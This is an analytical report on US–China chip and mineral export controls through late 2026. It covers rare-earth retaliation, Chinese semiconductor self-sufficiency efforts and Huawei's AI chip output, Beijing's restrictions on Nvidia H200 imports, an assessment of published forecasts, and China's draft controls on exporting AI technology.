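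Sanderson adds a motive unrelated to the United States. China imports much of its heavy rare-earth ore from Myanmar, where rebels had seized the main mining area and put a 20% levy on exports. Chinese imports from Myanmar in March 2025 were 89% lower than a year earlier. A government short of dysprosium and terbium might well restrict their export anyway. This motive fits the collapse in oxide exports, but it explains less well why China's list also included elements with different uses, such as scandium for aluminium alloys.

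The claim that China halted exports in May because of the Ascend guidance rests mostly on the order of events. The guidance came a day after the Geneva statement, and Chinese officials were plainly angry about it. But exports could also have stalled because the new licensing system was slow, and applications filed in April might still have been waiting in May. Geopolitechs describes the account that the guidance upset the Geneva deal as reported by the media but unverified.

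Sources disagree more sharply about the October controls. Sanderson calls them "clearly a reaction to US tariffs". Cui and CSIS connect them to the affiliates rule, and their case is better because the tariff truce was still in force, while Washington had repeatedly added Chinese companies to the Entity List since mid-September. The Chinese rules also copied the 50% ownership test that BIS had published ten days earlier. Beijing probably also wanted something to trade at the summit three weeks later.

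A forecaster whose model contained only chip policy would therefore have had a chance of predicting October and almost none of predicting April. In 2025 the response function *P*(*r* | *x*), China's likely reply *r* to a chip control *x*, also depended on tariffs, *t*. If tariffs are set independently of chip policy, then

*P*(*r* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*t*) × *P*(*r* | *x*, *t*)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose China has a 5% chance of cutting off rare earths in a year without steep new American tariffs and a 60% chance in a year with them. If steep tariffs have a 30% chance, the overall chance of a cut-off is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60%, or 21.5%. A forecaster who ignored the possibility of steep tariffs would have estimated 5%.

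This does not require much foresight about tariffs. Trump had campaigned in 2024 on a tariff of 60% or more on Chinese goods, so a 30% chance would have been a cautious estimate by that November. It was harder to foresee that a dispute over tariffs could change chip policy. China answered a tariff by withholding rare earths, and Washington then made concessions, including a chip licence, to obtain them. China's ban on dual-use exports to Japan's military in January 2026 had even less to do with chips. CSIS reports that China's rare-earth shipments to Japan fell 78% in the first two months. Japanese firms process materials for American chip and defence companies.

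### How far the truce changed American technology controls

CSIS argues in *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* that Washington conceded a great deal. In London, American officials bargained over controls they had always called non-negotiable. CSIS believes that allies will now hesitate to adopt controls that Washington may trade away, and that bargaining with the controls has left the United States unable to use them as intended. It also reports that every American export control action that might affect China had in effect been on hold since the Busan meeting. The Commerce Department had added 264 Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2024, so a halt was a large change.

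The US also made a serious concession on the affiliates rule. Without the rule, a listed Chinese company can set up a new subsidiary and keep buying through it until BIS finds and lists that subsidiary, then set up another.

There is a case that the core controls held, since Washington lost little by withdrawing measures it had only recently imposed. It lifted the restrictions on ethane and design software within weeks of imposing them, and suspended the affiliates rule after six weeks. The 2022 to 2024 rules on advanced chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment all survived the truce. The main exception was Washington's willingness to license some Nvidia chips for China. China also kept its April licensing requirements in place.

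Events in late 2026 have strengthened this second view. In June China's commerce ministry objected to an American move to close "regulatory loopholes" in the chip controls, as Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reported. Washington went much further in November, when BIS (2026) announced a rule against remote access, meaning the use of American AI chips over the internet from data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies that are based in China or have a parent there. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. It took effect on November 19, the day Trump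 and Xi met in Shenzhen.

CSIS's description of a general pause was therefore out of date by the end of the year. The truce had delayed new American controls for months and was still keeping the affiliates rule out of force, but it had not stopped Washington from tightening the chip rules. For forecasts of how many chips China can obtain, the delay matters more than the survival of the 2022 rules, because a year without a new round of controls gave Chinese buyers more time to use whatever gaps the last round had left.

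China's reaction to the November rule offers limited evidence of how strongly it will defend the truce. On November 17 the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, the ministry's suspension of the gallium and germanium ban was about to expire. The ministry could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse, but it extended it.

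## Building chips at home

While China's government used minerals as leverage, it kept funding a domestic chip industry that would need fewer foreign machines. Forecasters expected this response more than any other. It is still hard to tell how much of this spending the controls caused, because China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules.

### Funds, city money and purchase rules

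The national fund, nicknamed the Big Fund, buys stakes in chipmakers, toolmakers and design firms. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019. A third round in 2024 raised 344 billion yuan ($49 billion), according to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, written after Huawei launched a surprisingly advanced phone in 2023, puts total state support for chip self-sufficiency, including the fund, at more than $100 billion. In September 2023 the government also let chip companies deduct 120% of their research costs for tax purposes.

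Chinese city governments take some of the biggest risks. According to Sinolytics' *Chinese memory chips*, Hefei put up 80% of the first 18 billion yuan for ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), now China's leading maker of working memory, and kept supporting it through years of losses. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, attributes CXMT's rise to long-term state investment, technology transfer, and recruitment.

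Chip factories have little reason to risk their wafers on an unproven machine, so funding alone does not get a toolmaker its first customer. Beijing has addressed this with an unpublished purchase rule. Three people told Reuters that a company seeking approval to build or expand a chip factory must show, through its procurement tenders, that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese. Officials relax the rule for advanced production lines, where Chinese tools are not yet good enough, but eventually want factories to use only Chinese equipment. The rule applies even where foreign machines are still available, so it is a form of purchase refusal as well as domestic substitution.

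Chinese machines made up 35% of Chinese factories' equipment purchases in 2025, above the government's 30% target, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The share was above 40% for etching and for depositing films, 25% for measurement and 18% for lithography, where most of the machines were for older chips or packaging.

### Buying ahead of the controls

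Chinese companies also stockpiled foreign goods while they still could. Huawei built up about two years' supply of chips before the 2020 rules cut it off, then saved them for network equipment and its most expensive phones. SMIC stockpiled machines and probably spare parts. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the US Commerce Department approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for SMIC's suppliers.

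After October 2022 SMIC could still buy from Japan and the Netherlands, whose own controls took effect in July and September 2023. China imported $5.0 billion of chipmaking machines in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Industry sources told CSIS that toolmakers called their Chinese customers "non-market demand", meaning that these customers were buying for strategic reasons, not for profit. China's spending on factory equipment reached a record $49.5 billion in 2024 and then fell.

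Huawei stockpiled parts for AI chips too. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million AI processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. A die is a single piece of silicon, and Huawei's leading 2025 processor used two. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms acquired about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months of 2024, before the American memory controls took effect, and assumes that 80% went to Huawei.

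Stockpiles make a control look weak at first. Huawei's output in 2025 included chips that used Korean memory bought in 2024, so it understated the effect of the memory controls. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026, so the controls' full effect should show up about two years after Washington announced them.

### Seven nanometres with older machines

SMIC was selling 14-nanometre chips in 2019, so it already had most of the equipment for 7 nanometres. Industry sources told CSIS that factories sometimes reuse more than 90% of their machines when they move between neighbouring generations. Washington put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020 to keep it from making chips at 10 nanometres or below. But officials were told to presume denial only for items "uniquely required" for such chips, and almost nothing except extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners met that description.

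By July 2022, and possibly a year earlier, SMIC was selling simple 7-nanometre chips for cryptocurrency mining. In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro, a phone with a much more complex 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. The phone showed that the October 2022 rules had not pushed SMIC back to older technology. It was weaker evidence that SMIC could keep advancing under those rules, because SMIC had begun work on the manufacturing process, which it calls N+2, by early 2020.

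SMIC makes these chips with immersion scanners, the best type of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine. A layer of water between the lens and the wafer lets them print smaller patterns than dry scanners, but they cannot print the finest lines of a 7-nanometre chip in a single exposure. SMIC therefore splits the pattern for one layer across several masks and exposes the wafer once for each, so that the lines from one exposure fall in the gaps left by another. This takes more scanner time, and the exposures must line up to within a few nanometres. TSMC also made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV.

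A subsidised company can bear the direct cost of making 5-nanometre chips without EUV. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, estimated that this would raise the cost of lithography by 55–60%. Lithography accounts for about 30% of the cost of processing a 5-nanometre wafer, so processing would cost only about 20% more, though defective chips can add far more.

If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is

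*Y* = e^(−*DA*)

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the die. Patel and colleagues heard from Chinese sources that *D* was about 0.14 at SMIC, roughly twice TSMC's level on comparable processes. Epoch AI uses a 70% yield for a phone chip as an illustration, which corresponds to a *D* of about 0.26. The table applies both values to dies of different sizes.

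| Die | Area | Yield if *D* = 0.14 | Yield if *D* = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor (Kirin 9020) | 137 mm² | 83% | 70% |
| Ascend 950, Huawei's 2026 AI chip (one of two dies) | 400 mm² | 57% | 35% |
| Ascend 910C, Huawei's 2025 AI chip (one of two dies) | 665 mm² | 39% | 18% |
| Close to the largest printable die | 800 mm² | 33% | 12% |

Nobody outside SMIC knows the true figure. CSIS's sources put its yield at about 50% in 2023, well below what either value implies for a phone chip, and some commentators claimed 10%. The formula also does not account for dies that work but run too slowly to sell. Even so, it explains why a company that can mass-produce 7-nanometre phone chips may struggle to make AI processors, and probably why Huawei moved to smaller dies in 2026. CFR calculates that the 950, which uses the smaller dies, has less processing power than the 910C it follows.

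SMIC has since introduced a denser process, N+3. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights identified it in a Huawei phone processor but expected low yields to make it unsuitable for data-centre chips. Epoch AI, however, believes that Huawei uses it for the Ascend 950. N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC is also slower. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to finished package, while similar work at TSMC takes about three.

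Volume has grown quickly nonetheless. In 2023, one of CSIS's sources thought SMIC was using about a third of its 35,000 advanced wafers a month, or fewer than 12,000, for 7-nanometre chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC would be able to make 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, and forecast 60,000 for 2026 and 80,000 for 2027. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of these, so it no longer expected SMIC to be the bottleneck.

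### How Epoch AI arrives at less than 4%

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Memory is scarcer than processor dies, so Epoch AI first calculates how many chips each source of memory can supply. It then converts those chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022. An Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion low-precision operations a second and an H100 about 1,979 trillion, so each 950 counts as roughly half an H100. The table follows the same steps.

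| Chip | Memory source | Units in 2026 | H100 equivalents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, and Huawei's output is 3.8% of that. The share could be as high as 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty range. More than 40% of Huawei's total depends on foreign memory, and the part that uses Chinese HBM equals about 0.5% of Nvidia's output.

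Some of the comparison's inputs are weak. Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggled memory from unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors and calls that estimate highly speculative. The comparison also covers only one Chinese company, Huawei. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If each matched an Ascend 950, adding them would raise the Chinese figure to about 5% of Nvidia's. However, comparing processing power alone overstates Huawei's position, because its software is much less mature. The AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on hand, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

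Forecasts of Huawei's chip output have been poor. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei alone produced 800,000, the figure CFR had used as a deliberately aggressive assumption. Many of those chips contained Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, so the figures may differ partly because they count Chinese production differently.

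The research firm Bernstein projects that Huawei will have about 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026 and that Nvidia's share will fall to 8%, from 39% in 2024, according to Park's *The Great Decoupling*. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to meet 86% of the country's demand by 2030, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*.

These figures are consistent with Epoch AI's because they measure the Chinese share of what China buys. Suppose Chinese companies buy 100 equally powerful chips a year, 40 of them Chinese and 60 American. If either government stops the American sales and Chinese output stays at 40, self-sufficiency rises from 40% to 100% while the country gets 60% less computing power. A rising share can therefore be a sign of successful substitution or successful denial, and output figures are needed to distinguish the two.

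### Memory

HBM is hard to make because the manufacturer must stack thin memory dies and connect them vertically, and every layer must work. CXMT is well placed to learn how. CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working* reports that CXMT nearly tripled its total capacity, from 100,000 wafers a month at the start of 2024 to 290,000 at the end of 2025. But only about 5,000 of those 290,000 went to HBM, according to SemiAnalysis estimates that Epoch AI uses. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM capacity to reach 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

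That growth was hard to see in late 2026. Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year* (2026) reported in November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own brand of it without naming the manufacturer. Without the Chinese HBM that Epoch AI's estimate includes for this year, Huawei's output would fall from 3.8% to about 3.3% of Nvidia's. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that Huawei is also preparing to present a new HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the Korean chips now in mass production, but the design will not add to supply until a factory can make it.

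Prices are better evidence of scarcity. Huawei raised the indicated price of an Ascend 950DT card by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000. Nvidia's $40,000 B300 offers 3.4 times as much processing power per dollar as the Ascend card at the assumed price, and more than six times as much at the new price.

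More memory alone will not close the gap. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in processing power per gigabyte of memory grows from about 2.7 times to 9 times. As a result, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM alone rises from 0.5% of Nvidia's to only about 1%. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, still no more than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

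### Chinese lithography machines

China now makes immersion DUV scanners. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* identified the producer in July 2026 as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that had taken in teams from earlier lithography ventures. The company reportedly plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML typically deploys roughly 130 immersion machines a year.

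The Chinese machine can reportedly print 28-nanometre chips in one exposure and reach 7 nanometres with several. But nobody has published its speed or how accurately it aligns exposures, which largely determine whether a factory can use it profitably. The *Financial Times* compared the prototype it was developed from to a model that ASML launched in 2008. Many critical parts come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the small output in 2026 to late deliveries of these parts.

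Huawei is paying for much of the lithography supply chain and persuading factories to test the results, according to *Financial Times* reporting retold by Stanciuc (2026) in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*. The flagship machine uses lenses from Zeiss, a German company that says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. A domestic scanner built with foreign parts protects China somewhat against a ban on finished machines, but much less against a ban on components.

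EUV is further away. A prototype in Shenzhen has generated EUV light, but as of August 2026 it had not exposed a wafer. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people familiar with the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes a 15-watt light source that a start-up showed in October. ASML's production machines need about 600 watts.

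### What the controls added

The Big Fund's earlier growth gives one rough baseline for what China would have spent without the controls. The second round of the fund was 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown by the same proportion, it would have been about 300 billion yuan instead of 344 billion, so about an eighth of it looks like a response to the 2022 controls.

That calculation is based on two earlier rounds, and the second may have been partly a response to American policy. According to CSIS, Beijing's thinking changed in 2018, when Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE and chip self-sufficiency became a matter of national security as well as industrial policy. Together, the controls since 2018 may therefore have added much more than the 2022 controls alone.

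The two available data series on Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market disagree about whether it grew mostly before or after the October 2022 rules. Doug Fuller of Copenhagen Business School, whom CSIS cites, estimated that the share rose from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022. The industry association says it rose from about 10% to 35% in the three years to 2025. Fuller's figures imply that the share nearly tripled before the rules could have had much effect and grew more slowly afterwards, while the association's imply that it more than tripled after them. The two series probably count different things, so joining them would be a mistake.

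**The strongest evidence that controls sped up substitution** comes from individual companies. A former employee of Naura, China's largest toolmaker, told Reuters that chipmakers such as SMIC had preferred American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" until export restrictions left them no choice. That matters because toolmakers improve their machines by seeing them fail in working factories. Naura also developed a replacement for a part in machines that the American company Lam Research could no longer service. It seems to have had little reason to do so while Lam could still service them.

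Naura filed 779 patents in 2025, more than double its annual number in 2020 and 2021. Its revenue rose from 6 billion yuan in 2020 to 27 billion in the first three quarters of 2025. These figures fit the argument but don't prove it, since a company that grew that much for any reason would probably file more patents. Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, presents a sevenfold rise in CXMT's quarterly revenue as part of a drive that American controls are accelerating. But CXMT's chief executive credited new capacity and higher prices during a memory shortage.

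The memory maker YMTC is a better test. It abandoned a planned 232-layer storage chip after Washington blacklisted it in December 2022, then resumed advanced production with the help of subsidies, using Dutch and Japanese machines, American machines it already owned, and Chinese machines that were getting better. By the third quarter of 2025 it supplied 13% of the world's flash storage chips. But YMTC had been preparing since 2019, with more than 800 staff working full time to replace American suppliers. The threat of controls seems to have contributed as much to this substitution as the controls themselves.

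**The case that controls slowed China** rests mainly on EUV. CSIS's sources said that ASML had been about to ship EUV machines to China and that SMIC was planning to develop an EUV process with European laboratories. The Dutch government stopped this in early 2020 under an informal agreement with Washington. Otherwise, SMIC would very likely have had the machines for years. Epoch AI expects that without them SMIC will get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres before the end of the decade. This effect predates the 2022 rules, but later rules mostly caused the memory shortage, since Huawei would otherwise buy HBM from South Korea as Nvidia does.

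SMIC's plans from before it was blacklisted offer a more direct comparison. In June 2020 a Chinese brokerage reported that SMIC intended to build capacity for 35,000 7-nanometre wafers a month, without giving a date. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC had passed that capacity by the end of 2025. The controls did not prevent this expansion, though they may have delayed it or raised its cost. They did keep SMIC from advancing to chips made with EUV.

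Comparing types of equipment also gives some support to those who doubt that denial has accelerated China's toolmaking. Analysts put China's self-sufficiency at about 50% for tools that clean wafers and remove photoresist, while the industry association puts it at 18% for lithography, where the restrictions are tightest. If denial were the main driver, Chinese tools should have gained most where foreign ones were hardest to get. But lithography is also the hardest technology to copy, which could explain the whole difference. A convincing study would follow each type of tool before and after its foreign suppliers were cut off.

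Separating the two outcomes resolves much of the dispute. The controls probably increased the share of Chinese tools in Chinese factories and reduced the number and quality of AI chips that China could make. Inferior tools can cause some of that reduction. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributes delays in CXMT's HBM both to requirements to use domestic suppliers and to technical barriers. Over a longer period, the first effect could outweigh the second, but only if Chinese tools become good enough to make up for the ones China was denied.

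The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips will test this again, because it also covers manufacturing. Before the rule, a Chinese company could have a chip of 16 nanometres or below made abroad without a licence if the foundry or packaging firm verified that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 经济观察报, reports that the rule ends this exemption, so designers of phone, car and optical chips must seek American approval or move to Chinese factories. SMIC will gain customers, but they will compete with Huawei for the same production lines. Shares in the AI chip designer Enflame fell 20% on the day the rule took effect, which suggests investors did not expect Chinese factories to replace the lost capacity soon.

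### The predictions of 2020 to 2022

The clearest failure was American policymakers' expectation that they could hold Chinese chipmakers at older technology or force them back to it. SMIC passed the 10-nanometre limit set in December 2020 within about a year and a half. The October 2022 rules did not push it back, and YMTC retreated only temporarily.

In October 2022, Gregory Allen predicted a "devastating blow" to China's advanced chipmakers, which has proved partly right. Huawei's AI chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, and its output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. But SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre chips has roughly quadrupled since 2023. Predictions that China would keep depending on foreign equipment have held up better, because it still makes every advanced chip with ASML's machines.

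Khan and Flynn's claim that advanced factories would be "nearly impossible" without foreign machines remains untested, because China has never had to do without them. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would come closer to testing it. The bill would ban the servicing of immersion scanners already installed at five leading Chinese chipmakers and press the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. It is also too early to settle whether Allen was right that the rules would prevent an all-Chinese supply chain. Varas and Varadarajan's assumption that China would eventually meet about 85% of its own chip demand cannot be settled yet either, because they gave no date.

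Aishengna's machines should provide the next useful evidence. If SMIC or another customer uses them to make saleable wafers at a reasonable yield, and Aishengna delivers close to 20 machines in 2027, an all-Chinese production line will look much more plausible than it did in 2022. If the machines remain in testing, or the Japanese parts stop arriving, Allen's judgement will look stronger.

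## Refusing American chips and controlling Chinese AI technology

China's chip industry needs customers as well as machines, and Beijing can give it more customers by refusing American chips. A forecaster who treats Chinese demand for those chips as fixed can predict American policy correctly and still overestimate how many reach China.

The number of licensed chips that enter China in a year cannot exceed the smallest of three numbers:

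*M* = min(*W*, *D*, *B*)

American chip sales to China can't exceed the smallest of three numbers: how many chips Washington licenses, how many Chinese companies want to buy and how many Beijing allows in. While Washington banned its best chips, its limit was the lowest, and nobody needed to estimate Beijing's. Once Washington relaxes the ban, Beijing's limit can become the lowest, and then further American licences don't increase sales. Beijing can also change its limit in response to Washington's, because a larger supply of American chips is a bigger threat to Huawei's sales.

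### Micron and the stalled mergers

Beijing refused chips from Micron, another American company, before it refused Nvidia's. In May 2023, seven weeks after opening a security review of Micron, China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying the company's memory chips. It alleged serious security risks but published no technical findings. The ban did not cover Micron's other Chinese customers, and the operators could buy from Samsung, SK Hynix or Chinese makers instead.

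China can also hold up mergers between foreign chip companies, because firms with large enough sales in China need its market regulator's approval. The regulator can stop a deal by waiting until the merger agreement expires. Qualcomm gave up its $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP in July 2018, during that year's trade war, because approval never came. Intel gave up its $5.4 billion purchase of Israel's Tower Semiconductor for the same reason in August 2023 and paid Tower a $353 million termination fee. Daly and Schneider listed merger approvals among China's options in 2021, but a delay is hard to count as retaliation because the regulator announces nothing.

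### The H20 in 2025

The US government barred sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, but in July Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences. In August the Trump administration said Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had sold no H20s to China in the quarter to July. Nvidia thought it could ship $2–5 billion worth in the next quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

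Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of the chip, according to the software company VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November earnings call. That was at most 2.5% of the sales Nvidia had thought possible. Beijing had discouraged purchases, and its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. But Beijing's refusal was probably not the only cause of the low sales, because Washington had still not published a rule for the 15% arrangement by late August, and Nvidia also blamed growing Chinese competition.

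### The H200 in 2026

The H200 was harder to refuse than the H20. Huawei's main AI chip for 2026 is reportedly about 2.8 times as fast as the H20, but according to Tom's Hardware it trails the H200 in processing power and memory speed. After meeting Xi in late 2025, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy H200s, and in January 2026 Washington began to consider licence applications one by one. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the chips had to travel from Taiwan to China through the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff.

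By May Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but Nvidia had not shipped any H200s. The newsletter AI Central reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. Chinese buyers could not meet both governments' conditions, because Washington required them to use the chips only inside China and Beijing had told them to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

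Beijing then relented slightly. In July The Information, a technology publication, reported that officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train AI models. For inference, which means running trained models, Beijing wanted them to prioritise Chinese chips. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) described the first deliveries in August, of about 10,000 chips each to ByteDance and Tencent. The table expresses the latest figures in the formula's terms. They come mostly from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), and the licence allowance comes from James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

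| Quantity | H200 chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| *W*, American licences | Ten companies, reportedly up to 100,000 each |
| *D*, Chinese demand | No total; about 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong |
| *B*, Beijing's approvals | Possibly fewer than 200,000 in total |
| *M*, known deliveries to the mainland | About 10,000 each to several companies |

Chinese companies still wanted more American chips than the two governments let them have, which drove up prices. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

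Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter to October 25. At an assumed price of about $30,000 each, that would pay for 80,000 H200s. The sales cannot have included the whole Hong Kong stock, because each chip would then have cost only $4,000. Nvidia's August outlook for the quarter had assumed no such revenue from China. The sales show that treating Beijing's refusal as total was also a mistake.

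On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume, but she gave no reason. Washington had issued its rule against remote access the day before, and Nvidia had changed chief executives the previous week, so the halt is poor evidence of Beijing's policy. The earlier refusal is much better documented.

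### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

Before the summer, the researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% to come from legally imported H200s and 25% from Huawei chips made in China. The rest would come from smuggled chips and from Huawei chips made illegally abroad.

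The 60% share assumes that Beijing would let in a large number of H200s. Grunewald's summary of the forecast gives no separate probability of a refusal, so the interval has to cover that risk along with all the others. It covers most of that risk, since without any H200s, the other sources at their expected levels would supply 128,000 B300-equivalents, just below the bottom of the interval.

A B300 has roughly 2.4 times the peak speed of an H200 on 8-bit numbers. Grunewald may have used a somewhat different ratio, but at 2.4 the H200 part of the forecast comes to about 460,000 chips. The last column uses the same ratio, and its Huawei figure is the Epoch AI estimate from the discussion of domestic production.

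| Source | Forecast (B300-equivalents) | Evidence by early December (B300-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Legally imported H200s | 192,000 | About 4,000 for each company with 10,000 chips; 250,000 held in Hong Kong |
| Huawei chips made in China | 80,000 | About 370,000 for the year, some with foreign memory |
| Smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad | 48,000 | No total for 2026 |
| All sources | 320,000 | Not yet known |

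H200 deliveries so far are far below the forecast. Even 80,000 chips would be only about a sixth of the 460,000. But Beijing could still admit the chips in Hong Kong this year, which would put H200 imports above the forecast. Those chips may also already count. Grunewald excluded rented chips because the Chinese user does not own them, but a Chinese company may well own chips in a Hong Kong warehouse.

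The 60% share for H200s looks doubtful whatever Beijing decides. If Huawei makes 370,000 B300-equivalents, China would have to import more than 1.3 million H200s to reach that share, and Washington has licensed a million at most. The forecast total could still be close to right, because an overestimate of imports and an underestimate of Huawei's output would partly cancel. Someone who checked only the total would then conclude that Grunewald had judged Chinese policy correctly. Judging the forecast fairly requires full-year estimates for each source, which will not exist until some time in 2027.

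The forecast also shows how a single central estimate can hide how much the result depends on one decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 600,000 H200s enter China if Beijing approves large imports and 50,000 if it does not, and that approval has a 75% chance. The average is about 460,000 chips, which matches the H200 part of Grunewald's forecast but is far from both outcomes. Publishing the two outcomes and the 75% would give readers much more information and let them revise the forecast as news arrived from Beijing.

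Forecasters had warnings on which to base such a probability. Nvidia's H20 sales had fallen far short of what the company thought possible in late 2025. But Chinese companies had no chip equal to the H200, which gave Beijing a good reason to accept it. A forecaster could reasonably have thought approval more likely than not.

The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The estimate assumes the chips are exported, so the likely effect of issuing licences also depends on how likely Beijing is to admit them.

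Refusing H200s at home also hurt Chinese AI developers less than the import figures suggest, because they could use better chips abroad. Grunewald noted that ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle might have 250,000 B300-equivalents in one Southeast Asian cluster by the summer. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly in foreign data centres. The American rule of November restricts that option. This makes refusing H200s more damaging for China and could lead Beijing to admit more of them if Nvidia resumes shipments.

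### The draft controls on AI technology

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Exports of 14 would be banned and exports of the other 26 restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

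Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, explained the AI entries in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. They fall into three areas:

- **Data.** The draft would ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever the model's size.
- **Sensitive uses.** It would restrict agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, above a certain level of performance. It would ban their export if they mainly serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.
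- **Computing hardware.** It would cover technology for designing AI chips and for the fast links between chips in large clusters.

The catalogue also contains numerical thresholds, such as more than 10^26 computing operations, more than two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and capability among the world's top ten. A model could fall below the last threshold simply because foreign models improved. The United States used the 10^26 figure in a January 2025 rule on exporting the weights of closed AI models, but abandoned the rule four months later. Here again, an American rule was a fair guide to the form of a Chinese one.

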